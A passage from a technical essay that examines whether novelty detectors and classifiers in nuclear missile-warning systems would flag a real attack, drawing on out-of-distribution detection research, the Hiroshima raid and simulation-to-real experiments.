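One way to use this is to keep some behaviour out of the tests. A missile might, for instance, release a kind of decoy in war that it has never released in a test. The US military calls such hidden behaviour "wartime reserve modes". The Joint Chiefs' manual describes them as characteristics and operating procedures that work best if the enemy doesn't know about them, so forces reserve them for war and seldom or never use them beforehand. They can involve weapons, sensors, communications or countermeasures. *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cites a 1987 plan for putting these modes into practice.

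Other nuclear powers presumably do the same, though there would be little public evidence if they kept the secret well. If so, even a complete record of an enemy's tests would be a biased sample of how its weapons would behave in a war, and data from more tests of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

Attackers also adapt once a war has started. Iran began in 2026 with mass barrages and later moved to smaller, more precise attacks on valuable equipment. Analysts told BBC Verify that the change caught American forces off guard, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*. Scanlon (2026) reports that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90% by late March, so the switch may have been partly forced. Either way, a classifier trained on the opening week would have learned patterns that no longer held over the next month.

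An attacker can hide only so much. A missile has to burn a lot of fuel to reach another continent, and the exhaust will be bright. A country that wants to destroy hundreds of targets at once has to launch a lot of missiles. Keeping capabilities secret until an attack is also risky, because a decoy that has never flown may not work. I expect more surprises in decoys, jamming, timing and targets than in the basic appearance of a launch.

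The attacker can also make the attack look as familiar as possible. It could stage false alarms beforehand so that crews get used to dismissing them, or time the launch to coincide with an announced test. A novelty detector would help little then, because the attacker would be choosing inputs that resemble the training data.

### The attack that looked ordinary

The first nuclear attack looked much like a routine flight from the ground. By August 1945, the people of Hiroshima knew what a large raid was like, because American bombers had repeatedly attacked the nearby port of Kure. Their own city had seen very little bombing. Atomic Archive's *The Bomb* mentions one small raid in April, when a single B-29 dropped ten bombs, and after that only occasional reconnaissance and leaflet flights. The National WWII Museum's *The Most Fearsome Sight* says the city had not been bombed at all, perhaps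 because it leaves out a raid that small. It adds that the alarm sounded every morning when American weather planes came over, so people weren't particularly worried by it.

The City of Hiroshima's *The Realities of the Atomic Bombing* records that an air-raid warning was issued at 12:25 a.m. on 6 August, the day of the attack, and that the authorities lifted it at 2:10. The siren sounded again at 7:09 for a single American aircraft at high altitude. The all-clear came at 7:31, and people left the shelters to have breakfast or go to work.

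A weather plane called Straight Flush, scouting ahead for the bomber, had set off the siren. At 7:25 its crew told the crew of the Enola Gay that the sky over Hiroshima was clear, according to a timeline in the Los Angeles Times (1995). The Enola Gay arrived with two observation aircraft. The Twentieth Air Force's *Final Report, 509th GP Special Bombing Mission 13* (1945) puts the bomb's release at 23:15 Greenwich time on 5 August, or 8:15 a.m. in Hiroshima, 44 minutes after the all-clear. The three planes flew at 30,200 feet and met no Japanese fighters.

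A classifier trained on earlier flights over Hiroshima would probably not have identified the atomic bombing mission as an attack, and a novelty detector would probably not have flagged it. Small groups of B-29s flying at high altitude in the morning were familiar. Three aircraft instead of one was a slight difference, but a detector sensitive enough to flag it would probably have flagged many harmless flights too. The bomb was new, but nobody on the ground could see that until it exploded.

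A modern attack could be ordinary in the same way. If Russia fired another Oreshnik at Ukraine during a conventional barrage, this time with a nuclear warhead, the launch would probably look much like the one in 2024. The missile, the size of the raid, the state of the sensors and the surrounding war could all be familiar.

So the second step of the argument is too broad. A huge intercontinental raid would almost certainly be out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on recordings of whole attacks, even though most of its missiles might look normal individually. But a single nuclear missile in a conventional war might not be out-of-distribution at any level the sensors can measure before it explodes.

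## How a novelty detector would treat an attack

The third step of the argument is that a working novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. But a detector reduces each input to a single score, so it can miss a raid that a different score would mark as extreme.

### From input to flag

Most detectors work in roughly the way that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe, by comparing a score with a threshold. Building and running one takes four steps:

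1. Engineers choose the features. These can be measurements, such as brightness or the number of launches, or the numbers that a neural network computes internally just before it picks a label.
2. They choose a formula that turns the features into a novelty score.
3. They compute the score for ordinary inputs that they kept out of the training data, and set the threshold so that only a small share of those inputs exceeds it.
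4. In operation, the detector computes the score of each new input and flags the input if the score is above the threshold.

Suppose the engineers have 10,000 held-out inputs and will accept a false-flag rate of 1%. They sort the scores and set the threshold just below the 100th highest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) gives 95% as an example of the share of ordinary data that should pass, a false-flag rate of 5%.

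None of these steps needs an example of a novel input, so engineers could build a detector for missile warning without any recording of a nuclear attack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends specifying a detector by its measured error rates instead of asking for a "robust" one. For a warning classifier, however, real data could supply only the false-flag rate, not the detection power, which is the probability that the detector flags a real attack.

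### Scores based on the classifier's output

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 100%:

probability of label k = exp(zₖ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

The simplest novelty detector flags an input if the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower maximum probabilities than inputs the classifier labels correctly. But the maximum probability by itself is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, its maximum probability averaged 91%.

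Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the same logits differently. They compute a quantity called the energy, which in its simplest form is

energy = −ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

Training tends to push the energy down for the training examples, so a high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar.

Suppose a classifier has the labels "test", "space launch" and "attack", and one input produces the logits 12, 11 and 10. The highest probability is 67% and the energy is −12.41. If another input produces 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is still 67%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the energy rises to −2.41, so a threshold of −5 would flag that input. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house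 number. The energies were much easier to tell apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

Neither score would necessarily flag a nuclear attack. If engineers had trained the classifier on simulated raids labeled "attack", a real raid larger than any of the simulations could produce an even higher logit for that label. The maximum probability would then be close to 100% and the energy very low, so both detectors would treat the raid as familiar. As Li and colleagues point out, such scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known label to assign. A new input doesn't always cause that uncertainty.

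If the classifier had no "attack" label, the outcome would be harder to predict. The logits might be low for every label, in which case the detector would flag the input, or the classifier might classify the input as "test" with high confidence.

### Scores based on distance and density

Other detectors ignore the classifier's verdict and measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. They first compute the average features μ of each class, then a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread around those averages and how they vary together. All the classes share one matrix. The squared distance of a new input with features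 x is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The detector computes this for every class and uses the smallest result. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales the differences, so five extra launches increase the result more if the number of launches rarely changes than if it changes often.

The method assumes that the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Recent work such as *MahaVar* (2026) still builds on this assumption, but it can be wrong. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on a trained network's features and found that they weren't Gaussian.

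"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" proposes a nearest-neighbour score, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The detector scales each input's features to a length of one, measures the distance from the new input to every training example, and takes the distance to the k-th closest as the score. For a training set of 50,000 small images, k was 50.

The choice of k matters a great deal when examples are rare. With k = 1, one recording of a 200-missile salvo could make the next such salvo look familiar. With k = 50, the detector would need recordings of about 50 similar salvos, and there may be only a few dozen useful recordings of any kind.

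Scaling the features to a length of one could also hide important differences in their overall size. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a version of the Mahalanobis score that does the same scaling and so no longer depends on that size. This may work well for photographs, but if a nuclear raid differed from earlier salvos mainly because some features were much larger, the scaling could remove much of the difference.

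Density is another possible score. A second model estimates p(x), the probability density of the training inputs at x, and the detector flags x if

p(x) < threshold

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The reasoning is that a classifier has probably had too few examples in a low-density region to make a reliable decision there. With a single Gaussian class, ln p(x) equals a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so density and distance give the same novelty ranking. Neural networks can learn far more complicated densities, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that some of these models give novel images a higher density than familiar ones.

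### Two hundred launches in ten minutes

An invented example with two features shows how a distance score would treat a raid. One feature is the number of launches in a ten-minute window, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 in the training data. The other is the average brightness of the exhausts, standardised so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the features are independent and there is only one class, the Mahalanobis formula reduces to

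D² = ((launches − 2) ÷ 3)² + brightness²

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) notes that, for Gaussian features, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With two features, 99% of ordinary windows score below −2 ln(0.01), or about 9.21, so the engineers use that as the threshold.

Suppose one missile goes up with a brightness of 0.5. Its score is (−1/3)² + 0.5², or about 0.36, so the detector does not flag it. If 200 missiles go up with the same average brightness, the score is 66² + 0.5², or about 4,356, more than 470 times the threshold.

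The detector would flag any window with 11 or more launches at that brightness. A day has 144 ten-minute windows, so a false-flag rate of 1% means one or two false flags a day. Raising the threshold to 18.42 would make false flags a hundred times rarer, and the smallest raid to cause a flag would grow only from 11 launches to 15. The detector would be just as likely to flag a large raid.

Without the launch count, the same raid would score 0.25 and pass easily, much as it would with a detector that checks one track at a time.

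The Gaussian assumption is wrong for launch counts. A bell curve with these numbers would put about a quarter of all windows below zero launches, and real launches come in bursts. Engineers would do better to set the threshold from held-out data than from the chi-square formula. Even with a more realistic spread, the detector might still flag the raid, because a detector based on a single average treats rare events as novel even when they are in the training data. If one window in every thousand contained a 200-missile salvo, the standard deviation would rise from 3 to about 7, and another salvo of 200 would still score over 800.

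### The cap on reported attacks

Suppose the system withholds the classifier's verdict whenever the detector flags an input. Let d be the detection power, and let s be the probability that the classifier outputs "attack" for a real attack that the detector has not flagged. The system reports the attack only if the detector passes it and the classifier then gets it right:

P(system reports attack | real attack) = (1 − d) × s

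Since s can't be more than 1, the result can't be more than 1 − d.

| Detection power | Highest possible chance of a reported attack | Chance if the classifier recognises 90% of unflagged attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.9% |

A better classifier can't raise the system's chance of reporting a real attack above this cap, and a better novelty detector lowers the cap. A detector that flags 99% of real attacks as novel would generally be considered excellent, but under this rule the system would have at most a 1% chance of reporting a real attack.

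The cap assumes that the system gives one verdict on the whole attack. A classifier that labels single tracks gives one verdict per missile, so even if the detector flagged 99% of 300 tracks, the classifier would still issue about three verdicts. A classifier for whole raids might also run repeatedly as more missiles appear. It could give a verdict on the first few launches before the raid was large enough to be flagged, but at that stage the attack would be hard to distinguish from a test or a small strike.

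If the classifier withheld its verdict during an attack, the satellites would still detect the launches and the crew would still have the tracks, so the attack wouldn't be missed. The cap limits only what the classifier can contribute to the attack assessment.

Abstaining on novel inputs is a common default in the research literature. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe detecting such inputs and abstaining as the simplest way to deal with them. Liu and colleagues write that a model should not make predictions for them. This makes sense for a medical scan, where a doctor can take over and usually has time. A warning crew can take over too, but it might have only a few minutes, and it would lose the classifier's verdict just when it had the most tracks to examine.

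The system could instead show the verdict together with the flag. If s_f is the probability that the classifier recognises an attack that the detector has flagged, then

P(system reports attack | real attack) = d × s_f + (1 − d) × s

Suppose the detection power is 0.99 and the classifier recognises 70% of flagged attacks and 90% of unflagged ones. A system that classifies flagged inputs reports about 70% of real attacks, compared with 0.9% for one that abstains on them. The detector and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the cap on reported attacks comes entirely from the rule for handling flags.

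Even if the system shows the classifier's verdict, the classifier may do badly on flagged attacks, and nobody can measure s_f without real examples. A crew would also have to decide how far to trust a verdict that came with a warning. But the fourth step of the argument combines two claims, that the detector would flag an attack and that the system would then withhold the verdict. Engineers can make the second claim false by having the system show the verdict with the warning.

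### A new kind of event or a familiar one in new conditions

Whether abstention discards anything useful depends on how the attack differs from the training data. Researchers distinguish two main types of difference: semantic shift, where the classifier has no label for a new kind of thing, and covariate shift, where a known kind of thing appears in new conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with one that has to recognise familiar objects at night.

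*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift formally. If X is the input and Y is the correct label, then

P(X) changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same

In a covariate shift, the inputs come from a different range but the rule connecting them to labels still holds, so a classifier that has learned the rule well may still give correct answers. It can't do so under a semantic shift, because the correct label isn't one of its options. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, concludes that the model should make no prediction in that case.

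For a classifier that labels whole raids only as "test", "space launch" or "conventional strike", a nuclear attack would be a semantic shift. Every verdict it could give would be wrong, and some would be dangerously reassuring. Withholding the verdict would lose nothing, and the cap wouldn't matter because the system could never have reported a nuclear attack.

If engineers had trained the classifier on simulated nuclear attacks labeled "attack", a real attack would be closer to a covariate shift. The correct label would exist, and the classifier might well assign it. Abstaining could then discard a correct classification, which would be a real drawback of the cap.

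The same missile can also cause different shifts for different classifiers. A missile of a type that has never flown is a semantic shift for a classifier that identifies missile types, but only a covariate shift for a filter that separates real missiles from false tracks, because "real" is still the correct label. A well-tested missile on a new route over the Arctic is a covariate shift for both.

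Adding the label would also change what the detector flags. In the earlier example, suppose simulated attacks make up half the training data and average 250 launches, with a standard deviation of 28. The Mahalanobis method uses one shared spread for both classes, so the standard deviation for launches becomes about 20. If the threshold stays at 9.21, a real raid of 200 launches scores 2.5² + 0.5², or 6.5, and the detector doesn't flag it. The detector would still flag raids of 62 to 190 launches, which are too large to be ordinary and too small to match the simulations, and raids of 310 or more. It would treat up to 61 launches as ordinary, compared with 10 before.

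So whether the detector flags a real attack depends on how closely that attack resembles the simulated ones in the features the detector uses, not just on the label "attack". *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats both semantic and covariate shift as matters of degree, which seems right here. A real attack might closely match a simulated one in size but differ greatly from it in timing or sensor damage.

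Hodge and colleagues list danger and rarity among the reasons a whole class may be missing from the training data, and danger among the reasons some conditions within a known class may be missing. A nuclear attack could be missing in either way, depending on what the engineers simulated.

In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. A nuclear-armed Oreshnik in a conventional barrage comes close to this. A novelty detector compares only inputs, so it would have nothing to flag.

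### What a working detector should flag

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should aim to flag the inputs the classifier gets wrong, rather than novel inputs.

The researchers illustrate the difference with a network that sorts pictures into ten categories. It classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly. When they made the pictures brighter, its accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step shown, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the pictures became out-of-distribution. A monitor that flagged everything from the first step on would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one at that step. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a detector should keep the inputs the model gets right and reject the others.

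The cap would do no harm if the monitor flagged only the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of real attacks. A perfect error monitor would flag the other 30%, so its detection power would be 0.3 and the cap would be 70%. The abstention rule would then remove only wrong verdicts, and the system would still report every attack the classifier recognised.

A perfect novelty detector applied to the same classifier would flag every attack that differed from the training data. If all of them differed, the system would report no attacks, not even the 70% that the classifier had right, although the detector would be working as designed. Under a semantic shift, flagging novel inputs has the same result as flagging wrong verdicts, because every verdict on a new kind of input is wrong. The results differ under a covariate shift, where the classifier can still be right about a novel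 input. This is the more likely case if the classifier has an "attack" label.

An error monitor for nuclear attacks would be hard to build, though. Guérin and colleagues point out that error monitors and novelty detectors use the same methods and learn from the same training data, but differ in how researchers test them. Testing an error monitor means comparing the classifier's answers with the correct ones on labelled examples. That is easy with pictures of cats and trucks. For nuclear attacks, the labelled examples would all be simulated, so engineers could learn which simulated attacks the classifier gets wrong, but not which real ones it would get wrong.

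Another approach is to check how the classifier reached its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes this for software that helps aircraft land. Its monitor checks whether the network's internal representation of the image contains the features the network relies on for its prediction. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. A similar monitor for raids might check that an "attack" verdict came from the number and spread of the launches and not from a quirk of the simulator. It could accept the verdict on a raid much larger than any in the training data if the classifier was using sensible features. But engineers would still have to decide which features are sensible for an event that nobody has observed.

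## Whether detectors flag what they should

In the example of 200 launches in ten minutes, the detector flagged the raid because engineers had given it the launch count as a feature. Many detectors in the research literature instead use features that a neural network learns during training. Such a detector can flag an attack only if those features reflect what is new about the attack.

### Features that training removes

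Training shapes a network's features to separate the training classes, and it may drop anything that doesn't help with this. Suppose a classifier sorts launches into "test" and "space launch" using one internal feature:

z = a × burn time + b × number of launches

Space rockets usually burn for longer than missiles, so training gives a useful value to a. But if nearly every test and space launch in the data involves a single rocket, the number of launches doesn't help tell them apart. Training methods commonly penalise large weights, which pushes b towards zero. If b ends up at 0.0001, going from one missile to 300 changes z by only about 0.03. The classifier then labels the raid as it would label one missile with that burn time, probably "test", and with about the same confidence. A detector that uses z or the logits can barely distinguish the raid from that single missile, but one that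 used the raw launch count would flag the raid easily.

An unflagged verdict can also be right. A filter that separates real missiles from false tracks doesn't need the number of launches either.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured this loss in image classifiers. They trained a standard network on eight sets of pictures, each from a single domain, meaning one source or style. The network had 2,048 internal features, but in six of the eight sets their variation filled only about as many dimensions as there were classes. For a set of satellite photographs sorted by land use, with seven training classes, it filled about eight dimensions.

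In 38 of 40 training runs, novel pictures still varied more in the neglected dimensions than familiar ones did. But detectors had trouble using this difference. A Mahalanobis detector had to flag 26% of ordinary pictures to catch 95% of pictures from other domains, and 70% to catch 95% of pictures from new classes within the same domain. At random, it would have had to flag 95%, so the detector was better than chance but far from usable in a warning centre.

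The 70% figure is probably more relevant to missile warning. If the satellites were undamaged, the same sensors would record a nuclear attack as more bright points against the same Earth. That is closer to a new class within a familiar domain, a problem Yang and colleagues call "largely unsolved". An image full of glare from a high-altitude explosion might count as a different domain, which detectors handle better.

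The researchers repaired part of the loss by training the network to reproduce some of the features of a second network, which had learned from much more varied pictures. This lowered the false-flag rates from 26% to 14% for other domains and from 70% to 59% for new classes.

The group had tried a simpler repair in an earlier paper, *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025). They used the more widely trained network as a filter to check first whether a picture belonged to the right domain. On the satellite photographs, the filter cut a nearest-neighbour detector's false-flag rate from 31.3% to 1.5% for pictures from other domains. For new kinds of land use, the rate rose from 48.4% to 49.6%. The filter couldn't help with those pictures because it correctly accepted them as satellite photographs.

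The 2025 paper also proves that training on one domain removes all information about the domain from the features, provided the network keeps only what it needs to predict its labels. Real networks keep more than that, which fits the traces found in the later experiments.

### Novelty and what detectors measure

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula will not fix detectors built on a classifier. A detector should determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data, but neither the input's distance from the training features nor the classifier's uncertainty between labels measures that directly. They wanted to know how often this leads to the wrong answer.

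One experiment used a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly labelled 95% of new pictures from those three classes. When the researchers gave it pictures of dogs, the features it computed almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features.

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

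Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

It is easy to find failures in small networks with two or three classes, so larger tests are better evidence. One such test covered 14 well-known models and used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the ordinary data. The novel pictures came from three other collections: objects outside the 1,000 categories, surface textures, and plants and animals. Each threshold let 95% of the ordinary pictures pass, for a false-flag rate of 5%. When the detector used the highest class probability, an average of 66.5% of the novel pictures also passed, so its detection power was only about a third. The energy score and two similar scores also let through more than 60%.

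Confidence scores failed on ordinary inputs too. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's confidence is low. When the researchers used confidence scores to distinguish these photographs from novel objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6. In missile warning, crews might similarly get flags for familiar missiles because two types are hard to tell apart.

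Detection was even worse in a text experiment. The model sorted pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time. With the threshold again set to pass 95% of ordinary pairs, at least 95% of pairs based on image captions also passed, so detection was no better than chance. But the same three labels fit the caption pairs, so the model may have classified many of them correctly, and a monitor meant to catch errors could be right to let those through.

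Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both ordinary and novel pictures to find out how much of the failure came from the features themselves. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the novel inputs in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier couldn't fully separate novel pictures from ordinary ones in the harder sets. A better score is unlikely to remove the remaining error.

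Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to what made the pictures novel. When the researchers used the novel pictures to choose the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at recognising textures, plants and animals. Engineers building a nuclear warning classifier would have to choose features without knowing how a real attack would differ from the training data.

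### Remedies that fell short

The same paper examines the usual proposals for improving detectors. Combining distance with confidence helped on textures but did not consistently help on the other datasets. Larger models did better, but overlapping features still limited the largest one, which was trained on images from across the internet. Even the simple classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar objects had an AUROC below 0.95 when it used that model's features.

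Another proposal is to show the classifier some outliers during training and teach it to be unsure about them. This improved the detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures by more than 10%. A warning classifier trained this way might become worse at recognizing a well-known missile seen through a damaged sensor.

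Engineers could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra class filled with simulated attacks would likewise probably catch real attacks that resemble the simulations and miss some of the others.

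Another common method is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. But models trained on more of the same data tend to agree more, even about inputs unlike any in that data. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a single model got worse at detecting novel inputs as the training set grew. Training on more recordings of ordinary launches could therefore make this kind of detector less likely to flag an attack.

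Density models can also miss unfamiliar inputs, even though they learn what the training data look like rather than how to sort them. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on pictures of everyday objects gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of those objects. The house numbers had similar average pixel values but varied less, which put them near the centre of the training data. A density detector might fail to flag smooth, almost blank images from a damaged sensor for a similar reason.

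A density also leaves out half of the comparison. The odds that an input x is novel depend on how often each source produces it:

odds of novelty = [p(x | novel) ÷ p(x | ordinary)] × odds before seeing x

Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 have the same density under the ordinary curve, so a density detector gives them the same score. But the novel source produces 2 about seven times as often as the ordinary source, and it almost never produces −2. A detector could use this difference only if it had some information about the novel source.

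Li and colleagues use these two curves to show that a less accurate model of the ordinary data can be a better detector. They also found that a density model of real image features, from ImageNet, became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar objects as they deliberately made it fit those features worse.

### When detection is possible

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about the novel inputs. For example, suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and a novel source produces only inputs that resemble the other 99%. The detector will flag none of them, which is worse than flagging 1% at random. Engineers can change how the detector scores inputs, but some other novel source will then evade it.

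This result covers every conceivable novel source, including many that would never occur. An attacker who makes a raid look ordinary can get closer to the worst case than a natural source is likely to. But an attacker can't hide a large raid completely, so engineers can reasonably assume it will involve many bright exhausts.

Building on 2022 work by Fang and co-authors, Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They call detection learnable if a method trained only on ordinary data can, given enough examples, get as close as desired to the lowest possible error with high probability. They identified a condition that any learnable problem must meet and proved that detection is impossible in several settings. They add that the assumptions behind some of these proofs may not hold in practice.

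No detector can always be right if ordinary and novel sources can produce the same input. For example, no amount of training data would let a detector distinguish a conventional Oreshnik missile from a nuclear-armed one in flight.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can be impossible even when ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap. A finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the two, and the examples don't determine which is correct. Detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by at least a known distance. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false flags become rarer as the examples cover more of the ordinary region.

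Suppose a missile-warning detector uses only the number of launches in ten minutes. Its recordings of ordinary activity include every count from 0 to 15 and one salvo of 200. Engineers assume that any attack differs from all ordinary activity by more than 40 launches, so the detector accepts counts up to 55 and from 160 to 240. It flags a nuclear raid of 300, but it also wrongly flags a conventional salvo of 100 until the engineers add a similar salvo to the data. It would miss a nuclear raid of 210, which breaks the engineers' assumption because it differs from the recorded salvo by only 10 launches.

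If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs. Without that limit, the detector can still learn, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case. Similar results hold for inputs that have no gap between them but whose probabilities change smoothly.

### The case for current detectors

Garov and Chaudhuri are fairly optimistic about how detectors perform in practice. Detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests, and the researchers suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as gaps, that the most pessimistic theorems leave out. This is plausible for many everyday uses, but it doesn't establish that data from a nuclear attack would have those properties.

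Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that wrongly counted one of the classifier's training classes as novel. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 once the researchers fixed the mistake. The paper presents this finding as a complement to the criticism by Li and colleagues, not a rebuttal.

Researchers also disagree about whether compressed features are harmful. *BootOOD* (2025) uses the compression, because when each class forms a tight cluster at a similar distance from the centre, inputs that fall elsewhere can be easier to notice. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) also describes tight clusters as helping detection, though they may make the network worse at handling new data.

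In contrast, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing the clusters to be compact made detection worse, and *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes detectors' failure to notice simple geometric structures to compression. Both sides could be right about different inputs, because tight clusters make it easier to notice an input that lands between them but not one that lands inside a cluster, as the dogs did.

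### From simulated ships to a real frigate

These experiments mostly used ordinary photographs. A warning classifier trained on simulated attacks would face a further difference in a real attack, because none of its training attacks would have been recorded by real sensors. Military infrared research gives some idea of how much that can matter.

Westlake, Volonakis and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2020), trained a network to find ships using only simulated infrared images. They built computer models of ten ships and gave each one nine patterns of surface temperature. A simulator then rendered every version from 360 directions, three camera angles and ten distances, producing 972,000 images. During training, the software added clouds, waves, coastlines and sensor noise. The researchers tested the network on a real infrared video of a frigate sailing past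 a cluttered shore.

They used the F-score, which combines precision, the share of detections that were correct, with recall, the share of ships that the network found:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The network had an F-score of about 0.95 or higher on its simulated training images, but its best score on the real video was 0.42. Adding 8,343 ordinary photographs of ships to the training data raised this only to 0.50. When the researchers randomly altered the brightness of those photographs to imitate infrared images, the score rose to 0.96, with a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 93.2%. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, Westlake's doctoral thesis (2021), reports a similar score of 0.945.

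This shows that a network can do very well in simulation and badly on real images, and that a fairly small change to the training data can close most of the gap. But the evidence is thin. The test used a single video of one ship, and 0.96 was the network's highest score on that video, so it probably overstates the network's performance. The scores also ignored whether the network identified the type of ship correctly.

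The researchers didn't test a novelty detector. A detector that flagged the real video when the score was 0.42 would have given a useful warning. But if it had kept flagging the video after the improvement, because real images still looked different from simulated ones, it would have cast doubt on mostly correct detections.

A ship is also very different from a missile raid. The simulated ships were between one and ten kilometres from the camera, close enough to show their shape. A missile seen from geostationary orbit is a point of light, which may be easier to simulate because it has little detail. But a raid depends on timing, launch areas and the enemy's plan, and researchers can't use a real frigate to check any of those.

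### Which attacks a detector would probably flag

A detector that directly used the number of launches, their spread across the globe or the total brightness would very probably flag a huge intercontinental raid if its training data contained nothing similar. The difference would be so large that the formula for measuring unusualness would hardly matter, provided it didn't remove the difference by rescaling the data. An image flooded with glare would probably also be flagged, unless the detector relied on features that the background doesn't affect.

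The result is harder to predict when the detector uses a classifier's internal features. A classifier trained on simulated attacks might well have to rely on the number of launches to separate "attack" from "test", so its features would preserve that information. But it could discard details that never helped it classify the simulations, such as an unusual launch sequence or a new kind of decoy. The features of a real raid might then resemble those of the simulated attacks, and the classifier would confidently and correctly answer "attack" while the detector missed what was new and raised no flag. The same loss of detail might make a small nuclear strike look like a conventional salvo, and the crew would get a wrong verdict with no flag.

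The third step of the argument is therefore true only if a "working" detector means one that flags every relevant difference. Nobody has shown that an actual detector can do this. Detectors that score well on the usual benchmarks still miss many novel inputs, and they have not been shown to detect the less obvious features of a nuclear attack.

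## Realistic simulations and the confusion of exercises with attacks

The most direct remedy is to simulate attacks so well that a real one would no longer be novel. Saltini argued in a 2023 essay for the European Leadership Network that any neural network for nuclear warning would have to learn largely from synthetic data anyway. The Space Force already uses such data for other AI tools. Louque, in *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens*, describes a lab in Colorado Springs that first trains AI systems on synthetic data and checks whether they give the predicted results.

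### Varying the simulated attacks

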